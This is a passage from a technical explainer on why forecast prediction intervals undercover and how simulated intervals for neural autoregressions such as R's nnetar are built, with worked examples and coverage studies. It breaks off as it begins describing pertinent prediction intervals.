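At the 95% level, the plug-in interval covered about 76% of quarterly outcomes and 78% of monthly ones. Simulating the parameters raised coverage to 86% for quarterly series and 90% for monthly ones, which removed a little over half of the quarterly shortfall from 95% and about 70% of the monthly one. The gain was largest for short series.

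For quarterly data, the plug-in ratio had a median of 89 but a mean of 81, so a minority of very poor intervals pulled the mean down. Similarly, a few M3 series had no outcomes inside the interval. Heavier tails had little effect. When the experimenters drew a fifth of the shocks from a distribution with four times the variance, the plug-in mean for quarterly data rose only from 81 to 83.

These losses are far larger than the 2% widening calculated in the previous section for an AR(1) with 50 observations. A Holt-Winters model has three smoothing parameters instead of one coefficient, plus starting values for the level, the trend and each season, and the trend error accumulates. A seasonal model fitted to a few years of data has many parameters and a short series, and Chatfield expects parameter error to matter in such cases.

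*Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* uses the M3 data to compare two ways of fitting the ETS model with additive errors, an additive trend and no seasonality. The standard fit in R gives plug-in intervals, while the Bayesian fit averages over plausible parameter values. On the yearly series, the Bayesian fit improved the average scaled interval score of 90% intervals from 28.7 to 21.8. Part of the gain came from better point forecasts, so it doesn't isolate the effect of parameter uncertainty. On the longer series in the "other" group, the score worsened from 11.4 to 13.0. The Bayesian fit took about 14 seconds for a yearly series, compared with a hundredth of a second for the standard fit.

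### Chosen orders

Ellis, on Free Range Stats, measured how much choosing the orders from the data worsens prediction intervals. He simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations from an ARIMA(1,1,1) model, which has one lag, one difference and one past shock. For each series, he fitted two models to the first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. He gave one model the correct orders and estimated only its coefficients. For the other, R's *auto.arima* chose the orders.

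With the correct orders, coverage was just below 80% and 95%. With automatic selection it was clearly lower, and it fell further as the horizon grew. Every horizon uses the same series, so this decline is a true horizon effect, whereas Ellis saw coverage rise with horizon across M3. Snyder and colleagues found a less regular effect. Their plug-in ratio for quarterly data fell from 88 one step ahead to 78 at eight steps, while for monthly data it fell from 82 to 77 within six months and then rose to 88 at 24 months. Coverage therefore does not generally improve or worsen with horizon.

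Ellis suspects that the wrong amount of differencing causes most of the shortfall in coverage, which fits the previous section's comparison of a random walk with an AR(1) with φ = 0.95. If the software chose that AR(1) for a series that is a random walk, its 95% interval would cover at most 81% of outcomes 20 steps ahead, and fewer if the point forecast reverted towards a mean, since a random walk doesn't.

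Chatfield describes a real case in which two models, one differenced and one not, fitted the same data about equally well, but the differenced model gave much wider intervals. The series then rose sharply near the end, and the wider intervals turned out to be realistic. The difference in width was much larger than parameter uncertainty could explain.

Model selection causes another problem, which Chatfield takes from Picard and Cook (1984). A model chosen because it fits best will seem to fit better than it really does, since part of its good fit is due to chance. Its residuals are then too small, and so is the σ in the interval formula.

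Model selection does the most harm when data are scarce. Ebrahim and colleagues compared automatic ARIMA with a version given the true orders. On three non-seasonal processes with 24 observations, choosing the orders raised point forecast error by 10% to 14%. The problem was worse for seasonal models. Automatic ARIMA never selected a seasonal model when given two years of monthly data from a process with an evolving seasonal pattern, and automatic ETS seldom did.

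### Wrong models and changing conditions

In both experiments, the software searched a family of models that included the true process, and that process stayed the same. No real forecaster has this advantage, and Ellis points out that results on real data will generally be worse.

Ebrahim and colleagues removed that advantage for some of their processes. Besides linear series, they generated growth that levels off, demand with many zeros, and shocks whose size varies over time. Averaged over every process and length, the 80% intervals from automatic ARIMA covered 79.4% of outcomes, because intervals that were too wide for some series offset intervals that were too narrow for others. For a single combination of process and length, coverage was on average 6.6 percentage points away from 80% for automatic ARIMA and 10.1 points away for automatic ETS.

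Some of the widest intervals came from a process whose level jumps by ten times the standard deviation of its noise, 70% of the way through the history. Every classical method's 80% intervals covered between 96.6% and 99.9% of outcomes, because the software treated the jump as ordinary variation and so overestimated σ.

A break after the forecast origin has the opposite effect. Suppose a series fluctuates independently around a constant level, and the level shifts by two standard deviations just after the forecaster issues a 95% interval. The interval then has about a 48% chance of containing the next value. Chatfield gives the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf War as examples of events that suddenly shifted many economic series. He doubts that any method of computing intervals copes well with such changes. For everyday use, he prefers 90% or 80% intervals to 95% ones because the assumptions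 matter most in the extreme tails.

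## How are intervals simulated for a neural autoregression?

The ARIMA interval formula works because the psi weights don't depend on the series' values when a shock hits. In a neural autoregression, a shock might fade within a step when the series is low and persist when it is high. There are no fixed weights to square and add, so software has to simulate the intervals.

Simulating paths from a network requires an added assumption that each value equals the network's prediction plus a random shock from some distribution. Kourentzes (2019), in *Confidence Intervals with mlp forecasts*, explained that the R package nnfor gave no prediction intervals because it assumes neither a generative model nor an error distribution. He recommended building intervals from past forecast errors.

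### The network and its weights

An NNAR(p,k) model has p lags as inputs and one layer of k hidden nodes:

y_t = β₀ + β₁g(z₁) + … + β_k g(z_k) + ε_t, where z_j = γ_{0j} + γ_{1j}y_{t−1} + … + γ_{pj}y_{t−p}.

In a similar R model documented by Di Narzo, each hidden node takes a weighted sum of the last p values and passes it through an S-shaped function, g(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}), whose output lies between 0 and 1. The prediction is a weighted sum of these outputs plus a constant. According to the textbook section *Neural network models*, g dampens extreme inputs, and a network with no hidden nodes is a linear autoregression. A seasonal version also uses values from the same season in earlier years. For example, an NNAR(3,1,2)₁₂ model for monthly data has two hidden nodes and takes the last three months and the same month last year as inputs.

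The R function *nnetar*, described by Hyndman and Caceres (2024) in *R/nnetar.R*, first subtracts the series' mean and divides by its standard deviation. For non-seasonal data, it uses the number of lags that the AIC, a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, selects for a linear autoregression. The default number of hidden nodes is (number of inputs + 1)/2, rounded. The fitting routine starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the squared one-step errors. Different starts lead to different final weights, so *nnetar* fits 20 networks and averages their predictions.

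Hyndman's example on R-bloggers uses 114 annual counts of lynx trapped in Canada. The software's defaults give an NNAR(8,4) model, which has 41 parameters. Each of the four hidden nodes has eight input weights and a constant, and the output has four weights and a constant. The first eight years serve only as inputs, which leaves 106 observations for fitting the parameters.

Hyndman fits the model to Box-Cox transformed counts with λ = 0.5, so that the residuals have roughly constant spread. The estimated shock variance is 98.11. The same command in *Neural network models* gave 96.3, probably because the random starts differed. A variance of 98.11 is a standard deviation of 9.9 on the transformed scale, or about 4.95 on the square-root scale. If the network predicted 1,600 lynx for next year, with square root 40, the one-step 95% interval would be 40 ± 9.7 on the square-root scale, or about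 920 to 2,470 lynx.

### From shocks to percentiles

Hyndman's procedure for longer horizons is as follows:

1. Fit the network and keep its residuals.
2. Compute the prediction for the next period from the last p observed values.
3. Draw a random shock and add it to the prediction. The sum is the first simulated value.
4. Treat this value as an observation: put it first among the lags, drop the oldest lag and compute the next prediction.
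5. Add a new shock and continue in the same way to horizon h. The h values form one sample path.
6. Go back to step 2 with fresh shocks until there are 1,000 or more paths.
7. At each horizon, sort the simulated values. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the limits of the 80% interval, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

With 1,000 paths, the lower limit of a 95% interval lies between the 25th and 26th smallest values. If the model uses transformed data, the software simulates on the transformed scale and converts each path back before taking percentiles.

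*nnetar* averages the predictions of its 20 networks at each step, so disagreement among them doesn't widen the interval. The averaging also makes the simulation slow. A thousand 20-year paths for the lynx series take 400,000 network evaluations.

The function g limits how wide the intervals can get. Because each hidden node's output lies between 0 and 1, the prediction can never exceed β₀ plus the sum of the positive β weights, or fall below β₀ plus the sum of the negative ones. Simulated paths therefore can't wander without limit as a random walk does, so the intervals stop widening at long horizons, as they do for an AR(1). If the series is a random walk, the long-range intervals will be too narrow.

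Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, proved that percentile intervals of this kind approach their nominal coverage as the series gets longer. The proof assumes that the model has the correct form and that its estimated parameters approach the true ones. In short series the coverage is too low, because the simulation treats the fitted model as the true one.

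### A case small enough to do by hand

A simple function can stand in for the network: f(y) = 0.8y when y is above zero and 0.1y when it is below. This is one of Wu and Politis's test models. Suppose the last observed value is 1 and each shock is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The first prediction is 0.8, so the first simulated value is 1.8 or −0.2. From 1.8, the next prediction is 1.44, and the paths end at 2.44 or 0.44. From −0.2, the next prediction is −0.02, and the paths end at 0.98 or −1.02. The four two-step paths are equally likely, and their mean is 0.71.

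Without any shocks, the prediction goes from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64. A first shock of +1 raises the second prediction by 0.80, from 0.64 to 1.44. A first shock of −1 lowers it by 0.66, from 0.64 to −0.02, so no single psi weight could describe both effects.

For the same reason, the mean of the paths differs from the forecast without shocks. The upward shock raises the path more than the downward shock lowers it, so the mean is above 0.64. In a linear model, the two effects would cancel and the mean would equal the forecast without shocks. Here the gap grows with the horizon.

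| Steps ahead | Number of paths | Mean of the paths | Iterated without shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Without shocks, the forecast shrinks towards zero. But the mean of the simulated paths stays well above zero, because the series keeps four fifths of a positive value at each step and only a tenth of a negative one.

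### Which number is the point forecast?

In the source code of *nnetar*, Hyndman and Caceres compute the point forecast by iterating the averaged network without shocks, and they store the result as *mean*. They use the simulated paths only for the interval limits. Hyndman notes in a comment in *R/simulate.R* that setting every shock to zero makes a simulated path equal to the mean forecast. In the hand-worked case, *nnetar* would therefore report 0.64, although the simulated paths average 0.71. The point forecast need not lie at the centre of the interval.

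The newer R package fable returns the simulated values themselves as the forecast distribution (*R/nnetar.R*), so the mean it reports is the mean of the simulated paths, which is 0.71 in the hand-worked case. The two packages can therefore give different point forecasts from identical networks.

An experiment by Wu and Politis shows how much the choice can matter. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they simulated 400 observations from the model y_t = 0.2 + log(0.5 + |y_{t−1}|) + ε_t, with standard normal shocks, estimated its two constants, and forecast five steps ahead by each method. The table gives the mean squared errors.

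| Forecast | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1,000 simulated paths | 0.96 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| Iterated without shocks | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| Iterated without shocks, true constants | 0.96 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 1.56 | 1.63 |

At five steps, leaving out the shocks raised the squared error by 32%. Using the true constants didn't help, so estimation error can't be the cause. The mean of a distribution minimizes expected squared error, and any other forecast adds its squared distance from the mean. The extra 0.39 in squared error therefore implies that the forecast without shocks was typically about 0.6 away from the mean, more than half the shocks' standard deviation.

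The gap is this large because the function has a sharp corner at zero, where the series spends much of its time. Without shocks, the formula doesn't settle down. It has an equilibrium at about −0.18, but near that point each step multiplies the distance from it by nearly 1.5, so small differences grow. In one of Wu and Politis's runs, the shock-free forecasts from the true and the estimated constants were very different and even opposite.

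The gap nearly disappeared when the shocks followed a skewed distribution with mean 3 instead of 0. At five steps, the squared errors were 6.01 for the simulated mean and 6.02 for the estimated model run without shocks. With shocks of that size, the series moves around a level of about 5, where the logarithm is almost linear.

None of these models is a neural network, so 32% is not an estimate for *nnetar*. The gap will be large for a network that bends sharply within the range of the data and almost zero for one that is nearly linear. A user can measure this gap by simulating paths from the fitted model and comparing their mean with the reported forecast. The median of the paths is the best forecast for someone who wants a small absolute error rather than a small squared error, and it differs from the mean when the distribution is skewed.

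### Normal or resampled shocks

By default, both R packages draw normal shocks with the standard deviation of the residuals. If *bootstrap* is set to true, they resample the residuals instead, as they do for ARIMA and ETS models. They first subtract the residuals' mean, which, even if small, would otherwise push every path in the same direction at every step.

The choice matters most one step ahead, where all the spread comes from one shock and a few extreme residuals can set the limits of a resampled interval. At longer horizons, each simulated value combines several shocks, so individual residuals matter less.

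Even when the shocks are normal, the forecast distribution at longer horizons may not be, because the network transforms the shocks nonlinearly. In the hand case the shocks are symmetric, yet at three steps the highest path, at 2.95, is 2.21 above the mean and the lowest, at −1.10, is only 1.85 below it. Percentiles of the simulated paths reflect this asymmetry, whereas "forecast ± 1.96 standard deviations" always gives a symmetric interval.

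A Box-Cox transformation can make the variance of the shocks more constant, as both methods require, and can keep forecasts within the range of possible values. In *Neural network models*, an NNAR(9,5) forecast of sunspot activity goes slightly below zero, even though the true values can't be negative. Fitting the model to logarithms keeps the point forecast and every simulated path positive.

As with ARIMA and ETS models, users can supply their own shocks, as a table in *nnetar* or as a column of the data in fable. If *nnetar* transforms the series, the shocks must be on the transformed scale. The *nnetar* manual uses this option to replace the residuals with errors on held-out data, because an overfitted network's residuals can be far too small.

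### Defaults and the number of paths

The default settings of the two packages differ in ways that a user may not notice.

| Setting | *nnetar* in forecast | *NNETAR* in fable |
|---|---|---|
| Networks averaged | 20 | 20 |
| Intervals without asking | No | Yes |
| Sample paths | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Shocks | Normal | Normal |
| Point forecast | Iterated without shocks | Mean of the paths |

According to R-bloggers, *nnetar* leaves intervals off by default because the simulation is a little slow. In fable, turning simulation off puts all of the forecast distribution's probability on a single number. Any interval from it would have zero width because the software has not estimated the uncertainty.

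Percentiles from a finite number of paths have Monte Carlo error, so a second run with new random numbers gives slightly different limits. With N paths, the true probability beyond an estimated 2.5% limit has a standard error of about √(0.025 × 0.975/N). For 1,000 paths this is 0.5 percentage points, so the tail beyond the limit usually holds between 2% and 3% of the distribution. The last column of the next table assumes a normal forecast distribution.

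| Paths | Standard error of a 2.5% tail | Standard error of 95% coverage | Standard error of a limit, relative to half the interval's width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 4% |
| 5,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 2% |

One example in the *nnetar* manual uses 100 paths, which is enough for a quick plot but not for a decision that depends on the interval's limits. Intervals with higher coverage need more paths. With 1,000 paths, only about five lie beyond each limit of a 99% interval, and the standard error of the 0.5% tail probability is 0.2 percentage points, almost half of that probability.

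For 80% and 95% intervals, 1,000 paths are usually adequate. The resulting coverage error of 0.7 points is small compared with the seven points by which automatic ARIMA intervals fell short of 95% in Ellis's M3 test. Simulating more paths gives more precise percentiles for the fitted network, but it doesn't correct errors in the network or the shock distribution.

### Predictors from outside the series

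A neural autoregression can include other inputs, such as temperature, alongside the lags. It needs their future values to forecast, and Hyndman and Caceres's *nnetar* stops with an error if the user doesn't provide them. Every simulated path then uses the same values, as though they were certain. This is harmless for public holidays, which are known in advance, but for temperature it leaves out part of the uncertainty.

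Suppose the shocks to a bakery's daily sales have a standard deviation of 10 loaves, and each extra degree adds two loaves. If the temperature forecast error has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 6 loaves to the sales forecast, and the combined standard deviation is √(100 + 36), or about 11.7 loaves. A 95% interval simulated from the sales shocks alone, ±19.6 loaves, would then cover only about 91% of outcomes, even with a perfect model of sales.

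A forecaster can include this uncertainty by generating many possible temperature paths and simulating one sales path from each. The simulation function in Hyndman's code accepts a separate set of future predictor values on each call, so a short loop is enough. The temperature paths must be realistic, with warm days tending to follow warm days.

### Totals and whole-path bands

Sample paths contain more information than the intervals made from them, because they show how values at different steps vary together. For example, an inventory manager who needs a range for total sales over the next 12 days can sum each of the 1,000 paths and take percentiles of the totals. The manager can't compute this range from 12 separate intervals.

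Ignoring the link between steps can cause a large error, as the random walk shows. The first future shock affects all 12 values, so it enters the total 12 times. The second enters 11 times, and so on down to once for the last. The variance of the total is therefore σ²(12² + 11² + … + 1²) = 650σ², and its standard deviation is 25.5σ. Treating the steps as independent would mean adding the 12 separate variances, σ² to 12σ², which gives 78σ², or a standard deviation of only 8.8σ. A 95% interval based on 8.8σ would contain the total about half the time.

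Adding up the 12 lower limits and the 12 upper limits doesn't give a correct interval for the total either, because it assumes that all the errors are perfectly correlated. The resulting interval is 15% too wide for the random walk and about 3.5 times as wide as it should be for a series that fluctuates independently around a known mean.

Counting the paths that meet a condition also answers other questions about several steps at once. Nixtla's documentation gives two examples, the probability that an airline's passengers over the next 12 months exceed a capacity of 5,800 and the probability that an electricity price stays above $70 for at least three hours in a row.

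Paths can also produce a band that contains the whole future with a stated probability. One standard method has four steps:

1. At each horizon, compute the mean and the standard deviation of the simulated values.
2. For each path, find its largest distance from the mean at any horizon, measured in that horizon's standard deviations.
3. Take the 95th percentile, c, of these largest distances.
4. Draw the band at the mean ± c standard deviations at every horizon.

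The simultaneous 95% band is built so that 95% of the simulated paths stay inside it at every step. For a 12-step random walk with normal shocks, the band extends about 2.59 standard deviations on each side of the forecast, which makes it 32% wider than the separate 95% intervals. If the steps were independent, it would extend 2.86 standard deviations and be 46% wider. The separate intervals contain only about 79% of complete random walk paths. For skewed forecasts, a band based on percentiles at each horizon is better than one that extends equally far in both directions.

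Many newer networks predict all horizons at once, so they don't produce paths by feeding each simulated value into the next step. Nixtla's NeuralForecast library builds paths for them afterwards, using one of two methods. For a 12-step forecast, the Gaussian copula method draws 12 correlated normal numbers and converts each into a value from the forecast distribution for its horizon. The Schaake shuffle draws values for each horizon separately, then rearranges them so that their ranks follow the patterns in past stretches of the series.

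Neither method changes the interval at any single horizon, so coverage at each horizon can't show whether the paths are realistic. Nixtla's documentation compares the paths with history on the rank correlation between neighbouring steps and the average length of the longest run of months above their own median.

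## Why are intervals from neural and other nonlinear models too narrow?

A simulated interval shows the range of futures that the fitted network can produce. Undercoverage arises because the network differs from the real process or its simulated shocks are the wrong size. The sources of error that Free Range Stats lists for ARIMA models also apply here, and a flexible function makes several of them larger.

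### From shock size to coverage

The effect of a wrong shock size is the easiest to calculate. Suppose forecast errors are normal with mean zero, but the software estimates their standard deviation at 0.8 of its true value. The 95% interval then extends 0.8 × 1.96 = 1.57 true standard deviations on each side and covers about 88% of outcomes.

| Estimated shock size divided by true size | Coverage of a 95% interval | Coverage of an 80% interval |
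|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 92.2% | 75.1% |
| 0.8 | 88.3% | 69.5% |
| 0.7 | 83.0% | 63.0% |
| 0.6 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| 0.5 | 67.3% | 47.8% |

The 80% interval loses more percentage points of coverage because more outcomes lie near its limits. The table also applies when the shocks are right but the forecast errors are larger than the shocks. The ratio is then the standard deviation implied by the interval divided by the standard deviation of the actual errors.

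### Residuals shrunk by overfitting

According to the documentation in *R/nnetar.R*, overfitting can make the residuals far too small. The fitting routine adjusts the weights to reduce the squared residuals, so the weights fit some of the random noise in the data as well as the pattern, but they can't fit the noise in future observations.

In linear regression with n observations, p weights and shock variance σ², the average squared residual is σ²(1 − p/n). Errors in the estimated weights also add σ²p/n to the average squared error of a new prediction, if the new inputs resemble the old ones.

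The lynx network on R-bloggers has 41 weights and 106 usable observations, so p/n is 0.387. In a linear regression of that size with noise standard deviation σ, the residuals would have a standard deviation of √0.613 σ = 0.78σ, about two thirds of the √1.387 σ = 1.18σ for errors on new observations. A 95% interval based on those residuals would cover about 81% of outcomes, and an 80% interval about 61%.

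The problem is much worse for shorter series. With 50 annual observations and eight lags, only 42 observations would be available to estimate 41 weights. The residuals would be about a ninth the size of new errors, so a nominal 95% interval would cover about 17% of new observations.

Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p, here 65, would correct part of this, but *nnetar* prints the mean of the squared residuals as its variance. Hyndman's simulation code draws the shocks using the ordinary standard deviation of the residuals, which divides by 105.

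The previous section's interval for a prediction of 1,600 lynx ran from about 920 to 2,470. If the network overfitted as much as the linear regression, an interval allowing for both effects would run from about 650 to 2,980.

That is a rough upper limit on the loss of coverage, because a network usually has fewer effective parameters than weights. The effective number measures how strongly the fitted values follow the noise in the data. It is usually lower because different sets of weights can produce almost the same curve, and fitting often stops before the network matches the data as closely as it could. The 20 networks have 820 weights in total, but the effective number for their average is the average of their effective numbers, so it doesn't rise with the number of networks. With 20 effective parameters instead of 41, the 95% interval would cover about 90%. The limit is only rough because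 fitting also determines where a network's curve bends, which can raise the effective number above the number of weights.

Averaging the predictions of several networks improves the forecasts, but the intervals remain too narrow. When the networks disagree, the squared error of their average prediction is smaller than their average squared error by the variance of their predictions. This holds for both the observations used for fitting and new outcomes at the same inputs, so averaging shrinks the residuals along with the forecast errors.

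Other nonlinear models can overfit even more severely. Wu (2026), in *Prediction Inference of Time Series with Standard ReLU Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks with kernel regression, which predicts by averaging the outcomes that followed similar past values. With ten lags and 50 observations, few past situations resemble each other, so each fitted value mostly reproduces its own observation. In a simulation of this case, the one-step intervals from kernel regression had an average width of 0.08 and covered 2% of outcomes. The shocks alone required a width of 3.92 for 95% coverage.

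### Weights treated as known

Every simulated path uses the same fitted networks, as if their weights were exact. In the lynx calculation, correcting the shock size but ignoring the estimation error in the weights would leave the 95% interval with about 90% coverage.

Linear autoregressions have this problem too, as Helske and Nyblom (2015) note in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*. For ordinary regression with independent observations, Wu and Politis (2025) found in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks* that a standard normal interval covered too few outcomes even with normal data and a large sample. They attribute this to error in the estimated function, which the interval does not account for.

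Wu's simulations help separate this error from the shrunken residuals. Wu generated 1,000 series from each of three nonlinear processes with one, five or ten lags, fitted a network to each series and simulated 5,000 paths by resampling its residuals. The shocks had a standard deviation of 1. The second column below is the width of the nominal 95% interval divided by 3.92, the third is the root mean squared forecast error, and the fourth is calculated from their ratio. All figures are for one step ahead.

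| Process and length of series | Shock size implied by the interval | Actual error size | Coverage expected from the ratio | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lag, 50 observations | 1.05 | 1.12 | 93% | 93% |
| 1 lag, 500 observations | 0.99 | 0.97 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 lags, 200 observations | 1.03 | 1.31 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 lags, 500 observations | 0.96 | 1.22 | 87% | 88% |
| 10 lags, 200 observations | 1.01 | 1.35 | 86% | 85% |
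| 10 lags, 500 observations | 1.18 | 1.17 | 95% | 96% |

With 200 observations, the simulated shocks were almost the right size, yet coverage was 88% with five lags and 85% with ten. The forecast errors were about a third larger than the shocks because the network's fitted curve was wrong. Dividing by n − p would not have been enough, since even the true shocks would have given intervals that were too narrow.

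### Bias in the fitted curve

Part of a network's error is random and would change if the same process had produced a different history. The rest is bias, the error that would remain after averaging over many such histories. A network with too few nodes or too little training may flatten a sharp peak in the true curve, and a network that leaves out an important lag will miss that lag's effect. Averaging 20 networks doesn't remove a bias they all share.

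Bias shifts the interval. If the shocks have the right size but the forecast is half a standard deviation too low, a 95% interval covers 92% of outcomes and an 80% interval covers 75%. If the forecast is a full standard deviation too low, coverage falls to 83% and 60%, and nearly all the missed outcomes are above the upper limit.

Trend and seasonality are common causes of overly narrow intervals. *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* reports a 2005 simulation study by Zhang and Qi in which networks did much better on series adjusted for trend and seasonality.

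A large bias can also make the interval wide enough, because the errors it causes in the fitting data enlarge the residuals and therefore the simulated shocks. This probably explains the last row of the table above, for which Wu saved computing time by cutting the training from 100 passes through the data to 50 and updating the weights less often in each pass. The resulting intervals were about 4.65 wide at every horizon, close to the overall spread of the series, so the network had apparently learned little. Its 96% coverage resembles that of the uninformed forecaster in the first section, who issued the same interval every day.

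### One shock size for all conditions

The simulation draws every shock from the same distribution, whatever the current conditions. A Box-Cox transformation helps only when the size of the shocks depends on the level of the series.

Suppose there is a market near a bakery on half of all days, and the bakery's sales shocks have a standard deviation of 15 loaves on market days and 5 on ordinary days. The overall standard deviation is √((25 + 225)/2) = 11.2, so the one-step 95% interval is ±21.9 loaves. It covers nearly every ordinary day but only 86% of market days, or 93% of days overall. The 80% interval covers 66% of market days but 83% of days overall, slightly more than it should.

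A constant shock size therefore doesn't always cause undercoverage on average. Resampling the residuals would bring both averages close to nominal, but the intervals would still be too narrow on market days. A network can reduce this problem only if it outputs the shock size as well as the prediction, and *nnetar* networks have a single output.

### How one step's error becomes the next step's input

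Each simulated value becomes an input to the next prediction, so an error in the fitted curve affects the forecast again at each step. The error also changes where on the curve the next prediction is made.

Suppose the network's prediction is too low by 0.3σ at every input, and lowering the latest value by one unit lowers the next prediction by 0.8. The first forecast is 0.3σ too low. The second is 0.54σ too low, because it has the same 0.3σ error plus 0.8 × 0.3σ = 0.24σ from its low input. The fifth is 1.01σ too low.

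The simulated paths also spread out, but more slowly than the bias grows. Their standard deviation is σ at one step and 1.57σ at five. The bias therefore rises from 0.30 to 0.64 of these standard deviations, and the coverage of a 95% interval falls from 94% to 90%, then to 87% at ten steps. If shocks didn't fade, so that the 0.8 became 1, coverage would be 84% at ten steps and 73% at twenty.

The error in the curve is likely to be larger where the network had no data, although we have so far treated it as the same everywhere. A large simulated shock can push a path above every value in the history, where the fitting routine had no observations to correct the curve. The next prediction then depends mainly on the network's mathematical form.

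An *nnetar* network's predictions are bounded, so they level off outside the range of the training data. Suppose a bakery's sales follow a trend that rises by 2 loaves a month, with independent shocks of standard deviation 5. Sales have reached 100, and the network can't predict more than 105. Expected sales in 12 months are 124, but the upper limit of the 95% interval can be no higher than about 115, so the interval would contain the outcome only about 3% of the time. Differencing the series first, so that the network predicts monthly changes, avoids this particular failure.

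Networks whose output can grow without limit can instead produce simulated intervals that are far too wide. *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* describes a 2005 comparison by Teräsvirta, in which neural autoregressions fitted without constraints tended to give explosive forecasts. Removing the worst cases required hand-tuning or a filter on the estimated weights. Feeding simulated values back into the model therefore doesn't always cause undercoverage, but it does make long-range intervals less reliable.

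### Measured coverage on real series

Few published studies test the intervals from small neural autoregressions, and most applied work judges these models by their point forecasts. For example, *A Hybrid Approach Based on Seasonal Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average* compares an NNAR model with three others on scorpion stings in an Algerian province. Its comparison table contains three measures of point forecast error and a correlation, but no interval coverage.

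Wu ran the most informative test on real data, using seven yearly series of 300 to 350 observations from the M4 forecasting competition, each differenced once. The rolling-origin test used a fitting window of 50 or 100 observations and horizons of one to five steps, which gave roughly 200 to 300 origins per series. The table shows coverage averaged over series and horizons, again at a nominal 95%.

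| Lags | Network, 50 observations | Network, 100 observations | Kernel regression, 50 observations | Kernel regression, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.4% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| 5 | 83.9% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 51.0% | 14.0% | 29.0% |

Coverage fell as the number of lags rose, as the overfitting calculation predicts. Surprisingly, the networks did worse with 100 observations than with 50. Wu chose larger networks for longer series and trained for a fixed number of passes, so the longer series also led to more weight updates. The larger networks or the extra updates could have increased the overfitting, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

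Coverage varies widely around these averages when the network has many inputs. With ten lags and 100 observations, the standard deviation of coverage across series and horizons was 19 percentage points, compared with 2 points for one lag. Seven series are too few to show how often the worst cases occur.

Wu doesn't report 80% intervals. If the errors were normal and the intervals' only fault were being too narrow, 84% coverage at the 95% level would correspond to about 64% at the 80% level. Wu also used a single network with ReLU hidden nodes for each fit, whereas *nnetar* averages 20 networks with one hidden layer each. The table is therefore evidence about simulated neural intervals in general, and *nnetar*'s coverage could be better or worse.

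*Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (Petneházi, 2019) reports intervals that covered more outcomes than intended. The paper forecasts hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with two kinds of recurrent network, which carry information from one time step to the next. The networks were trained on the first 70% of two years of data. On the remaining 30%, the nominal 90% intervals covered 94% to 96% of outcomes, both one step and several steps ahead.

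For these intervals, Petneházi trained 50 networks on resampled stretches of the data and measured how much their predictions differed, without simulating paths. A further network used the data left out of each resample to estimate the size of the remaining errors, and this estimate could vary with the hour and the season. The variance of each interval was the sum of the variance between the networks' predictions and the variance of the remaining errors. *nnetar* leaves out the variance between networks and estimates the remaining errors from the data used for fitting.

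Feeding predictions back in as inputs roughly doubled the root mean squared error, from 46 to 91 rentals for one of the two network types, and widened the average interval from 143 to 372 rentals. If the errors had been normal with constant variance, a 90% interval for the forecasts several steps ahead would have been about 298 rentals wide, so the actual intervals were about 25% wider than that. Petneházi suggests that tuning the error network further could have brought the coverage closer to 90%.

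## Can the simulation be made to allow for an uncertain model?

A plug-in simulation draws its shocks from residuals that overfitting has shrunk, and it runs every path through the same fitted model as though that model were exact. Extra computing can reduce both faults. A forecaster can correct the shocks by using errors on data left out of the fit, and can allow for error in the model by refitting it to many simulated histories and measuring its forecast errors. Neither correction helps if the model has the wrong form or if conditions change after the forecast.

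### Shocks from data left out of the fit

A predictive residual is the error on an observation that the fitting routine did not use as an outcome. Wu and Politis compute one for each observation:

1. Arrange the data as a table in which each row pairs a value with the p values before it.
2. Delete the row for time t and fit the model to the remaining rows.
3. Predict the value at time t from the p values before it, and record the error.
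4. Do the same for every other row, then subtract the mean error from all the errors.

The value at time t stays in the table as an input to later rows. The simulation then resamples the predictive residuals instead of the ordinary ones and is otherwise unchanged.

In linear regression with n rows, m weights and shocks of standard deviation σ, the predictive residuals have a standard deviation of about σ/√(1 − m/n). For a linear model as large as the lynx network, with 41 weights and 106 rows, this is 1.28σ, compared with 0.78σ for the ordinary residuals and 1.18σ for errors on new observations. Using predictive residuals instead of ordinary ones would therefore raise the coverage of a one-step 95% interval from about 81% to about 97%.

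Deleting rows one at a time takes one extra fit per row, but cross-validation needs only one per group of rows. The R function *CVar* splits the rows into ten groups by default and, for each group, fits the model to the other nine and records the errors on the one left out. An *nnetar* user can then draw normal shocks with the same standard deviation as these errors and supply them in place of the default ones. Each of the ten fits uses only 90% of the data, so the errors tend to be slightly larger than the final model's errors on new data.

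Both methods require independent shocks. If neighbouring shocks are correlated, the rows around a deleted row contain information about its shock, and the calculated errors are too small.

Larger shocks don't fully correct intervals at long horizons. A predictive residual includes the error in the fitted model, but the simulation draws a new residual at each step, as if the model's error changed at random, whereas a fitted model tends to repeat its error. For the random walk with drift, fitted to 50 observations, the interval 40 steps ahead should be 35% wider than the plug-in interval, but predictive residuals would widen it by only about 1%.

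### Refitting to simulated histories

Forecasters can't measure the error in a fitted model directly because they don't know the true process. They can measure it in a simulation, where the fitted model itself is the true process. Wu and Politis use this idea to build what they call a pertinent prediction interval:

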